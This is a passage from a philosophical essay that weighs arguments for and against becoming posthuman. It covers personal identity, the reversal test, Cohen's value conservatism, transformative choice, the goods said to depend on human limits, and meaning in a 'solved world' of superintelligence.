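The ratings followed the same pattern, although the gap between memory and conscience was smaller and could have been due to chance. Yet about nine in ten people counted a single person whatever had happened to him. The Phineas story gave similar results: his change for the worse again scored higher than his change for the better (3.32 against 2.65), but 92% and 93% of participants counted one person. So when people say that someone is "not the same person", they mostly seem to mean that his character has changed. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom had already made this criticism in *Nothing Personal* (2018). Counting the people in a story is also a crude test, since readers may just count the characters, but it seems unlikely that so many of them thought the original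 man had died.

No survey could show whether Bloggs would really survive. Participants in these studies were also judging changes in other people, and Strohminger and Nichols point out that losing all your memories might seem much more serious to you than to your friends. The studies do show which changes would make friends and relatives feel that they had lost someone. On Parfit's view that is important evidence, because if numerical identity isn't what matters, similarity of character may be a large part of what does.

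People also seem to apply these judgements to themselves. In four studies of young, healthy people, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, found that participants were much less willing to take drugs that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits from least fundamental, such as reflexes and rote memory, to most fundamental, such as empathy and kindness. If that reluctance carried over to real products, people would accept drugs that improve concentration long before drugs that improve character.

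Philosophy, et cetera (2009) rightly objects that the research doesn't support some commentators' conclusion that few people want more empathy, because someone may refuse a kindness pill and still try to become kinder. Participants' reluctance to change fundamental traits with drugs also depended on wording. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they already were, instead of enhancing them, participants became as willing to change fundamental traits as superficial ones.

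## How to judge forms of life we cannot yet imagine

Someone could survive a change and still be worse off for it, so people who want to become posthuman need a way to tell whether the new life would be better than the old one. Nobody has lived a posthuman life, so they can't ask someone who has experienced both. Philosophers have proposed several other ways to compare the two lives, and most are more convincing for small changes than for large ones.

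### The best judges

John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Bostrom applies a similar idea to abilities. Someone with a fine musical ear knows what it adds to life, while someone who can barely follow a tune has to guess. Bostrom's impression, from anecdotes and personal observation, is that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. An extra $100 matters far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra musical ability doesn't seem to matter less to people who already have a lot of it. He thinks it would be strange if gains in ability stopped being worth having at the present human maximum.

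Gifted people might want to improve only because the very best performers earn more money and admiration. To set those rewards aside, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments. He guesses that the most gifted would still work at least as hard as the others to improve their abilities. That is plausible, but it would be unethical to run the experiment.

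Self-selection is a more serious problem, and Bostrom raises it himself in a footnote. Many fine musicians became so good because they cared about music more than other people did and practised for years. Their wish for more ability may have come before the ability, so it isn't good evidence of what the ability is worth. Similarly, marathon runners' enthusiasm doesn't show that most people would enjoy a marathon. To test an ability's worth this way, researchers would have to give it to randomly chosen people and see whether they came to want more of it.

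Disability provides better evidence, because few people choose it. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. This shows how badly people can misjudge a life they haven't tried. It also shows how well people adapt, but not that paralysis is an improvement. If posthumans were glad to be alive, that would be good evidence that their lives were worth living, but weaker evidence that their lives were better than ours.

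Mill's judges had experienced both of the pleasures they compared, but a brilliant mathematician has never had an ordinary adult mind, and nobody has had a posthuman one. Her wish to be cleverer is some evidence that the next small gain would be good for her, but much weaker evidence that a gain of 100 IQ points would be.

### A larger space of lives

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, and there is no reason to think our own brains can grasp every valuable way of living. People with longer lives, better minds and new emotions could live in many ways that we can't. Since the range of possible posthuman lives is so much larger than the range of human ones, it would be surprising if all the best lives were human.

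He later compared humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests, rivers and the sea stretching to the horizon. Nobody has explored this land, but the tribe could reasonably suppose it holds great riches.

The range of possible posthuman modes of being probably includes bad ones as well as good ones. Its size is a reason to expect the best of them to be better than human life, but not to expect that of one chosen at random. Bostrom needs only the first claim, because his thesis is that *some* posthuman modes of being would be very good. But for anyone deciding whether to become posthuman, it matters a great deal whether they can change back.

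Suppose human life scores zero, and the scores of posthuman ways of life follow a bell curve with an average of −10 and a standard deviation of 20. About 31% of them would then be better than ours. The table shows the average result of different policies.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stay human | 0 |
| Change once, permanently | −10 |
| Change once, and return if it is worse | +4 |
| Try ten ways of life, and keep the best or return | +21 |

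The numbers are invented, but they show that trying new forms of life can be worthwhile even when most of them are bad, provided the chance of being able to return is high enough. If the chance of getting stuck were above about 28%, a single trial would be worse on average than staying human.

The model assumes that explorers can recognise a bad life when they are living it. This is reasonable for someone who tries a new sense, such as infrared vision, and finds it distracting. It is less reasonable for someone who alters her emotions, since she might end up like the violinist who was glad to be counting blades of grass.

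### The reversal test

Critics of enhancement often worry that if everyone became more intelligent, people might get bored more easily, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest asking such critics whether it would be good if everyone became less intelligent. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be quite a coincidence, because intelligence could have settled at many other levels. If critics can't explain why the present level is best, they may be favouring it only because it is the present level, an error that psychologists call *status quo bias*.

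This bias is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who had a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group of customers had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that a majority of each happened to have the service that suited them best.

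The burden of explanation is sometimes easy to meet. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would need new clothes, doors and cars and would gain very little, so it makes sense to oppose both an increase and a decrease in height. A trait might also have evolved to a good level, as the size of the heart relative to the body probably has. Some critics don't defend the present level. Michael Sandel, who objects to parents designing their children, seems to think parents already control them too much.

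Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these answers works for intelligence. Schools might have to rewrite their lessons for cleverer pupils, but only once, and the benefits would last. Cleverer people might build more dangerous weapons, but they might also be better at preventing pandemics. This last comparison is the least certain, because one successful attack could outweigh many cures. Still, a critic who relies on the danger from weapons should explain why slightly *lower* intelligence wouldn't make the world safer.

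The test also applies to lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, President Bush's Council on Bioethics worried that longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It considered whether people should therefore want to undo some of the last century's gains in life expectancy, and said it would not favour this. It also denied that the present average was ideal, but it never explained why further gains would be harmful when the earlier ones were not. The council pointed out that the maximum lifespan had hardly changed. Bostrom and Ord reply that the same question can be asked about the maximum, and that hardly anyone would want to lower it to 100.

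### Poison in the water

To deal with the costs and risks of change, Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test*. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. The poison will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.

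Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover, and because the therapy is permanent they will end up more intelligent than anyone was before the disaster. Nearly everyone would say that they should not put more poison in the water to stop this. But anyone who says so accepts a rise in intelligence, along with any boredom and new weapons it brings, and Bostrom and Ord see no good reason to reject the same rise if there had never been any poison.

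The same thought experiment applies to healthy lifespan. Suppose pollution would take ten years off people's healthy lives and a drug that slows ageing would restore them. If the pollution then cleared, people would live ten healthy years longer than before, and nobody would recommend heavy smoking to undo the gain.

The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. Some readers may reject the second dose of poison because injuring people is wrong, rather than because they think the more intelligent society would be better. Bostrom and Ord ask only about consequences and set such moral limits aside, but it is hard for readers to be sure they have done the same. A version that avoids this problem would ask whether people should be pleased or sorry to hear that the poison was disappearing. Most would surely be pleased, which supports Bostrom and Ord's conclusion, though less dramatically.

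The simple reversal test is less conclusive when the change is very large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. It would be a coincidence if the best lifespan were within a year or two of the present one, but not if it were between 80 and 1,000 years. Someone who thinks 150 years would be ideal can welcome a ten-year increase and still believe 1,000 years would be worse than 80.

In another footnote, they imagine a long series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than anyone today. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. The question is awkward for a critic who can't name the exact point, but that doesn't prove there isn't one, just as a cook can ruin a soup with salt without knowing which pinch was too much.

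### Keeping what already exists

A person can prefer the present state without believing it is the best one. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. G. A. Cohen was a Marxist who spent most of his career arguing for equality, so his conservatism had little to do with party politics.

Cohen thinks we can value something for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of our own connection with it. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its unique material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should have left *David* alone, because someone who would swap it for any better statue doesn't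 really value *David*. The paper's example of the second is a bride who keeps her wedding dress and wouldn't exchange it for a finer one.

Cohen thought this applied to human beings. He called it "ghastly" to imagine a man steadily replacing his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He also doubted that we should use genetics to remove all our faults, even envy, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

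*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses Cohen's view to answer the reversal test. Someone can consistently oppose both a fall and a rise in intelligence if each would damage ways of life that people have reason to cherish. This preference depends on what happens to exist, but that doesn't make it irrational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Job has good reason to wish that the first ten had lived, even if the second ten were better children in every way.

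Nebel thinks a preference for the status quo is rational only if something valuable is at stake. If a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or confusion, many people would see no reason to refuse just because Britain has always driven on the left. He calls his answer to the reversal test only a "partial" rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the reason to keep things as they are.

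The story of the poisoned water gives a rough idea of how strong that reason is. When the poison disappears, the rise in intelligence will disturb existing ways of life as much as a deliberate enhancement would, so Cohen's principle gives people some reason to regret losing the poison. If most of them would be pleased anyway, the principle is too weak to rule out a modest enhancement. It might still count heavily against a change that swept away most of what people now care about.

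Cohen's principle can also support enhancement. Ageing destroys memory, hearing, strength and eventually the person, so Pugh and colleagues argue that a treatment to slow it would conserve something valuable, much as replacing crumbling stone conserves a building. We can also conserve something while changing parts of it. They point out that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's examples, acquired plumbing and electricity without becoming a different sort of place. Similarly, they suggest, people have become less violent and better at IQ tests over the generations without losing anything we should regret.

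They suspect that much of the attraction of Cohen's view comes from history. If Michelangelo had finished his *Eve* and immediately had a better idea for the same material, destroying her would seem much less terrible, because nobody would yet have loved her for centuries. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) similarly argues that someone who wants to produce as much value as possible can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, and so explain many of Cohen's cases without any special bias.

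Even if Cohen is right, his view doesn't imply that human life is better than posthuman life. Had we evolved to live for 500 years and never feel envy, he would have had the same reason to preserve that nature. Posthumans could use his argument to refuse to become like us. His argument therefore belongs with the level 4 objections, which concern whether *we* should change, and it gives little help in judging which life is better.

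### Whose standards?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different reason for doubting that posthuman lives would be better for us. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains that Agar welcomes enhancement up to roughly the level of the best humans, but opposes raising people far above Einstein's intelligence or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. Agar defends *species-relativism*, the view that some experiences and values are good for members of one species and not for members of another. (He also fears that posthumans would dominate humans, which is a separate objection.)

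If he is right, both of Bostrom's positive arguments face a serious problem. Posthumans might be the best judges of posthuman lives, but they would judge by posthuman standards, which humans needn't care about. Any wonderful things in the larger space of possible lives would be wonderful only for beings quite unlike us. A person who became posthuman might lose much of what she now rightly values and gain things that mean nothing to her until she has changed.

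Bostrom discusses a similar view, that becoming posthuman is no better for a human than growing into a rhododendron would be for a clover, because a thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron. He replies that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, as a clock "needs" winding, whereas people can want to become something they are not. Also, not every human need gives us a reason to stay human. For example, we have good reason to sleep only because we get tired, which is no reason to refuse a change that would let us do without sleep.

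He also argues that posthuman values might already be ours. On a theory he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, you value something if you would want to want it after thinking clearly and becoming fully acquainted with it. You might therefore value posthuman music without being able to hear what is good about it. The argument works well when the new experience answers a desire you already have, such as a love of music. It works less well when you would have to acquire new desires to appreciate the experience, because then it is unclear whether the values belong to you or to the person you would become.

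Blackford objects that the concept of species does little to support Agar's argument. Like biologists, Agar defines a species by which individuals can interbreed, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. But a woman who stayed young for 300 years could still have children with an ordinary man. Humans also disagree deeply with one another about values, and some have always resented human limits. No obvious human value requires everyone to remain human.

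Agar could give up the claim about species and say only that people should judge a change by their present standards. But this would also rule out many earlier changes. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe couldn't have foreseen poetry, music or science, and might not have wanted them. Blackford notes that our human ancestors might also have blocked many changes we now welcome, such as the decline of sexual taboos and of old justifications for war, if they had seen them coming.

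A consistent relativist could accept this and say that the *Australopithecus* tribe would have been right to refuse. On this view, we are glad that our ancestors changed, but we judge by standards that the change produced, just as posthumans would. This answer is coherent, but it implies that gaining all of human culture was not an improvement, which few people will believe.

We can also judge posthuman lives by how well they would provide things that both humans and posthumans could recognise as good, instead of relying on either group's standards alone. Almost any of our ancestors would have recognised some of our gains in this way, because they too wanted their children to survive and their pain to stop. A long life free of dementia does well by this test. New art forms that no human could appreciate might be just as valuable, but we have no way to tell.

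### Choosing without knowing

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach a person something she could learn only by having them, and that also change the standards by which she judges them. Having a first child is Paul's best-known example. Becoming posthuman would probably be a far more extreme case.

Such experiences cause trouble for the usual theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

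expected value = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is how good that outcome would be for the person choosing. If she can't know what an outcome would be like, she can't fill in its *u*. If her preferences will change, she also has two sets of values for *u* and no rule for choosing between them.

Suppose a man now rates posthuman life at 30 and human life at 60, but knows that if he changed, he would rate posthuman life at 95 and human life at 20. If he considers only his present preferences, he should refuse, and if he considers only his later ones, he should accept. If he takes a weighted average, he should accept whenever his later preferences get more than about 29% of the weight. But this method gives him no way to choose the weight, and his two selves may not be using the same scale.

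Blackford points out that people often make transformative choices, such as becoming parents, soldiers or doctors. They can do so sensibly because their present values include some openness to new ones, and they can also watch people who have already made the same choice. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between *aspiration*, in which someone works towards values she can already partly see in other people, and a more open-ended adventure. A medical student can imitate her teachers, but the first posthumans would have no one to imitate, so their choice would be a risky adventure.

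This seems right, but how much it matters depends on the change. A woman deciding whether to take a drug that prevents dementia knows enough about dementia to want to avoid it. She doesn't need to know what life is like at 200, because she can decide about the later centuries when she gets there. Someone considering an entirely new emotion has far less knowledge on which to base a decision.

People who refuse to change face the same problem, because growing old is also an experience they can't fully imagine beforehand, and it often alters what they want. A 30-year-old who turns down a treatment for ageing is choosing a life at 85 that she has never experienced. She has the advantage of being able to ask people who are 85 what it is like, but that doesn't make their life better than the one she turned down.

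Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That is a good reason to travel or learn an instrument, but a poor one for risking a permanent change unless the person cares a great deal about discovery, because they would make the discovery even if their new life were terrible.

### Small steps and drift

Bostrom recommends "careful, incremental exploration" of posthuman life, and Blackford wants people to reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, stopping along the way to take stock. This policy fits most of the arguments so far. The best judges and the simple reversal test are both most reliable about the next small gain. Small steps are also easier to reverse, and they give later users someone to learn from. If a few thousand people had lived for 20 years with better memories, others could ask them about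 it, and choosing the enhancement would be more like choosing to train as a doctor.

The first users would probably be volunteers who are unusually enthusiastic about enhancement, which brings back the problem of self-selection. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which volunteers get the treatment first and comparing them with those still waiting. Even then, the results would show only how the treatment affects people who want it.

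Some changes don't come in small, reversible steps. A person can't try out the genome chosen for them as an embryo and then exchange it for another. A person whose brain has been destroyed for scanning can't return to it. A society might also find widespread use of a drug hard to undo once people had built their careers, laws and families around it, even if each person could stop taking it.

The policy's main weakness is *drift*, in which acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable change, as they did for Gandhi with the murder pills. Suppose a woman refuses any step that would take away more than 2% of what she values, but judges each step only against the one before. After 50 steps, she could have lost 64% of what she originally cared about. She might never notice, because her standards would have changed too.

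Drift might happen even without a mistake. Nebel discusses the philosopher Larry Temkin's argument that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Suppose each step makes a life ten times longer and very slightly less rich. Every step might seem like an improvement, yet the last life in the series could be millions of years of an oyster's dim contentment. Many people would prefer 80 ordinary years. If Temkin is right, comparing each step with the last, however carefully, will not prevent this.

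One remedy is to compare each step with the starting point as well. If the woman decided in advance never to lose more than 10% of what she first valued, she would refuse the sixth step. But a fixed limit would also prevent good changes of mind. Someone who set one in 1700 might have ruled out ever accepting religious tolerance or the equality of women.

A better rule would treat a large departure from the starting point as a reason to stop and think, not as an absolute limit. The woman could then look for reasons that don't depend on her new state of mind, as a patient who has recovered from depression can. People who came to accept religious tolerance could give reasons that their opponents could understand, even if those opponents disagreed. If an enhanced person's only defence of her new values is that others would share them after the same treatment, she should reverse the enhancement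 while she still can, or at least take it no further.

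## What human limits are said to contribute to a good life

Some critics would object to posthuman life however carefully people approached it. They think courage, unconditional love, a sense of purpose and other goods depend on human limits, so anyone who removed the limits would lose the goods too. Some of these claims are causal, such as the claim that people with more time waste more of it, and evidence can count against them. Others are conceptual, so we don't need an experiment to assess them. For example, if courage means facing danger well, nobody could be brave in a world without danger.

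### Kass on finitude

Leon Kass argued in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001) that mortality is good for the individual. He set aside overcrowding and unequal access to life extension, and he saw nothing good in the death of a child or a young adult. He claimed that a limited lifespan keeps us interested in life, makes us serious, deepens our love of beautiful things and allows us to be noble, because only someone who can die can give up her life for something better.

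Leon Kass doubts that a longer life would stay interesting. He questions whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, or whether a Don Juan would feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. Perhaps they wouldn't, but that only means extra years might add less than earlier ones, and a bored player could take up something else.

The claim about seriousness is easier to test. Kass thinks most people need a deadline that is "not out of sight" before they will pursue anything worthwhile, and he points to Homer's gods, who are immortal and live frivolously. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid 60 students to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest, and those who set their own deadlines came in between. In a later field experiment by Alberto Bisin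 and Kyle Hyndman, students were keen to set their own deadlines, but doing so didn't help them complete more tasks. Kass is probably right that people work better under limits, and that the limits they choose for themselves are less effective. But people who didn't age would still face most of the deadlines that get people to work, such as exams, harvests and rent days.

Kass also concedes that a strong desire to understand does not need mortality to spur it, and that the best friendships seem able to grow indefinitely. He calls these rare exceptions. But understanding and friendship are much of what transhumanists want the extra time for, so this is a large concession.

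His point about beauty confuses the impermanence of beautiful things with the impermanence of the people who see them. Flowers may be more beautiful because they wither, but they would still wither if the people looking at them did not age. The reply to Scheffler also applies to his point about nobility, since people who had merely stopped ageing could still risk their lives for others.

Kass's better argument, which he doesn't include among the four benefits, is that time itself wears people down even if their bodies stay healthy. He thinks that after enough disappointments they stop being surprised or indignant, and the world depends on the young for fresh hopes. Openness to new experience does tend to fall in later life, but nobody has lived 80 years without an ageing brain, so researchers can't tell how much of the fall comes from the years lived rather than from brain ageing. If the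 years lived account for most of it, a society of healthy 500-year-olds with few children might become very stale.

Someone who agreed with Kass could refuse treatment and die at 90. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) doubts that such a choice could replace natural necessity. It quotes Kass's view that growing frail gradually loosens our attachment to life and makes death easier to accept. People who stayed healthy would never go through that, so they might never feel ready to die. This prediction is plausible, but it means that healthy people would keep wanting to live, which is an odd reason to think their lives would be worse.

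### Nussbaum on vulnerability

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's 1990 essay "Transcending Humanity" discusses Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and sails home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum argues that the virtues we admire make sense only for beings who can be hurt or go without. Courage requires a serious risk, and generosity requires someone who might lack something. In her view, a person who escaped all such vulnerability would not be a better human being, because our ideas of human excellence would no longer apply to her. Nussbaum still approves of struggling against particular limits, and she doesn't conclude that people should put up with hunger or disease.

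She and Scheffler both seem right about courage. But we don't usually preserve a danger for the sake of the virtue it requires. Nobody thinks a town should allow more fires so that firefighters can show their courage. We value that courage largely because it saves people.

New vulnerabilities would also replace old ones. A woman who never aged could still fail at work that had taken her a century, or see her children turn out badly, and she would need patience and loyalty to cope. Nussbaum later changed her mind about death in particular. Her 2013 essay "The Damage of Death" treats the idea that human values depend on mortality as a false consolation.

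### Sandel on giftedness

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, argues that genetic enhancement would be wrong even if it were safe and available to everyone, because it expresses a "drive to mastery" and makes people forget that their talents are gifts and not wholly their own doing. He thinks that being unable to choose what their children will be like teaches parents an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He predicts that if people could design their children and themselves, they would become less humble, take on a crushing responsibility for how everyone turned out, and feel less solidarity with the unlucky.

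Sandel uses insurance to explain how solidarity could be lost. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 will get an illness that costs $10,000 to treat. If nobody knows which ten, all 100 can insure themselves for $1,000 each. If a genetic test identifies the ten, the other 90 have no reason to stay in the scheme, and each of the ten must pay the full $10,000. Sandel fears that sympathy would collapse in a similar way. Successful people now have reason to share what they earn because they were lucky in their genes. If talents were a matter of choice, people without them would seem to have only themselves or their parents to blame.

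A government can keep an insurance scheme working by requiring everyone to join, as many countries do, even if people know their own risks. The argument about talent is also weak when applied to children whose parents selected their genes, because the children did not choose those genes. Their abilities are still a matter of luck, including the luck of having parents who could pay, so they have no better claim to be self-made than anyone else. The argument applies better to adults who enhance themselves.

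Sandel's prediction about responsibility is more convincing. He reports that players on some sports teams already criticise teammates for "playing naked", meaning without stimulants. Parents who declined genetic screening might well face similar criticism if their child became ill.

Whether designing children weakens parental love is a causal question. In 1995 Susan Golombok and colleagues found that parents who had used IVF or donated sperm were, on average, better parents than those who had conceived naturally. That counts against the idea that technology makes parents colder, but these parents had badly wanted a child and had not chosen its traits. A proper test would follow parents who chose an embryo for its predicted intelligence and see how they treated children who fell short of the prediction, as many would because such predictions are often wrong.

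Sandel approves of medicine because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. His argument therefore gives little reason to oppose treating ageing, which destroys those capacities. He mainly objects to an attitude, which he also finds in parents who use tutors and tennis camps to make champions of their children.

### Human nature as a standard

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel (2022), in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, argues that longtermists should care about keeping humanity human as much as about preventing extinction. He proposes a "Shakespeare test" for any future civilisation. A civilisation passes if its life still resembles something in the plays and its members can still appreciate them. Hoel thinks people could settle other planets and even get rid of disease and death and still pass, noting that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* is full of immortals. But he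 wants to prevent a genetically designed elite, a world run by machines with no consciousness, and the merging of many minds into one.

He supports his warning about designed children with a formula from evolutionary biology. A gene for altruism can spread when

*rb* + *Be* > *c*

where:

- *r* is how closely related the altruist is to those she helps;
- *b* is the benefit to those relatives;
- *Be* is the further benefit to her whole group;
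- *c* is the cost to her.

Parents who choose their child's genes have no selfish reason to count *Be*, so Hoel expects them to choose intelligence over empathy and sex appeal over warmth. But parents may want more for their children than competitive success. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of American parents said it was very or extremely important that their children grow up to help others in need, and 73% said the same of being ambitious. Their choices in a clinic might not match these answers, particularly if other parents were choosing ambition.

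Hoel's main argument is that our ethics can't be applied to inhuman societies any more than to lions, so we should stay human, where we can tell good from bad. But he repeatedly calls such societies horrors, which he couldn't do if we had no way to judge them. Uncertainty about them would be a good reason for caution, but not for staying human forever. Hoel admits that staying human has harms, which he thinks include racism, religious wars and possibly another holocaust. One reader answered that human short-sightedness is already destroying other species and threatening our own, and that we should edit it out.

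The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave a general reply to such arguments in "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009). Human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so calling a trait natural doesn't settle whether to keep it. We also wouldn't lose our standards of good and bad by changing our nature, because we already use them to judge it, as when we say that cruelty is natural but wrong. A critic might respond that the good traits depend on the bad, as love may depend on a capacity for jealousy. Buchanan sees no reason to assume this in general, so the critic has to argue for it one trait at a time.

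Kass urged respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) replies that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, and lists cancer, dementia and our readiness to commit murder and genocide. Kass also predicted that mastering our own nature would make us as docile as the citizens of *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that Huxley's characters aren't enhanced, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them.

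The International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians who advise the Vatican, gives a religious version of the argument from gifts in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). They believe that human beings know they are finite and long for something infinite, and that only God can satisfy this longing. They write that transhumanism seeks immortality within this world out of a presumption that is "both naive and arrogant". But they reject resignation as firmly as blind faith in technology, and they don't ask people to accept every weakness.

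Kass similarly thinks that the soul longs for wisdom, goodness or God's presence, and that more years would not provide it. If so, living for a thousand years would leave the longing unsatisfied, but so does living for 80, and a longer life needn't make it harder to receive whatever God offers. Kass answers that the pursuit of longevity distracts people from what they most need. That may be true of some people, though others might use the extra time to pray. Whether God will fulfil the longing is a theological question that scientific research on enhancement could not answer.

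Many believers picture heaven as a place without danger, scarcity or work, so they already accept that an existence without those limits can be perfect.

### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where superintelligence has arrived safely and people have used it well. He distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which machines do all the jobs, from *deep redundancy*, in which people have no practical reason to do anything. In a review for the Times of Israel, Daniel S. Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a deeply redundant world, tiny robots could keep him fit while he slept, and a machine could edit his brain to teach him French. In a "plastic" world, people could also rewrite their own desires and moods.

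Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure, with an education that prepared children for art, sport, nature and conversation instead of jobs. Some evidence supports this. Unemployment usually makes people much less satisfied with their lives, even allowing for the lost income. But when Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long unemployment into retirement, they found that satisfaction rose. Daily life had hardly changed, but nobody expected these people to have a job any more. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to meet that expectation, which might disappear in a world without jobs.

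Deep redundancy is more disturbing because it also affects private life. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs". The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who no longer feels that way about all her friends.

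Bostrom offers five answers, which he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent:

- *Pleasure.* People could feel far better than anyone does now, and he suspects that those who sneer at this would change their minds if they tried it.
- *Rich experience.* The pleasure could come from understanding deep truths or seeing great beauty.
- *Activity for its own sake.* People could sing, walk or drink tea because they enjoy it. He suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, might be as good as one a century earlier.
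- *Artificial purpose.* People could set themselves goals and forbid themselves the easy ways of reaching them.
- *Social and cultural entanglement.* Other people, or a tradition, might require you to do something yourself.

He also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. Urgent needs now draw attention away from these values.

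In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's answers as a series for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Some people are satisfied with drug-like bliss, others want to do something difficult, and the strictest want to make a real difference to someone. Bostrom's later answers are meant for the last two groups and depend heavily on how games work.

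### Suits's grasshopper

The philosopher Bernard Suits described a world much like Bostrom's in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller account, a game has four parts, which golf illustrates:

- a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole;
- permitted means, such as hitting it with a club;
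- rules that forbid more efficient means, such as carrying it there;
- an attitude, in which players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible.

On Suits's account, better technology doesn't spoil a game. A helicopter could take a mountaineer to the summit, but that wouldn't be climbing, just as dropping a ball into a hole by hand wouldn't be golf. Suits's hero, a talking grasshopper, concludes that if people had everything they needed, playing games would be the only thing left worth doing. Even work could return as a game. He imagines John Striver, who wants to build houses although he could have one instantly, and William Seeker, who wants to solve scientific problems without looking up the answers.

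The Grasshopper then has a vision of how this utopia would end. Striver and Seeker decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that a house built by hand is better than one made by a computer, and that long-solved problems need solving again. They convince everyone else, and the computers are banned. In time people forget that carpentry and science were ever games, and the work becomes necessary again.

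### Chosen handicaps and real needs

People still play chess even though machines play it better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost to an AI in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player there would be an entity he could not defeat. Amateurs who play for company or for the pleasure of a good move have lost little, while someone who wanted above all to be the best has lost that chance. AI systems are now solving open problems in mathematics by the dozen, and mathematicians may soon find out whether they lose as little as the amateurs or as much as those who wanted to be the best.

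Thomas Hurka argued in "Games and the Good" (2006) that games are valuable because they are difficult, and doing difficult things well is an achievement. He also thought that an equally difficult activity is better if its goal matters. That seems right, so a chosen handicap can provide most of what people enjoy about effort, but not the knowledge that someone needed the result.

| Activity | Could a machine do it instead? | Who loses if the person fails? |
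|---|---|---|
| Surgery that no machine can perform | No | The patient |
| Surgery that a machine performs better | Yes | The patient, needlessly |
| Climbing Everest on foot | No, because being carried isn't climbing | The climber |
| Giving a speech that a friend asked you to write yourself | No, because she wants your words | The friend |

The second row shows why people can't simply decide to keep real needs. Suppose a machine loses one patient in every 1,000 operations and a good human surgeon loses 20. If the surgeon insisted on operating so that her life had a purpose, 19 more people would die for every 1,000 she treated. Similarly, doctors are needed only because people get sick, but hardly anyone would keep malaria to give doctors a purpose. So even if games are worth less than real work, the loss may be well worth accepting.

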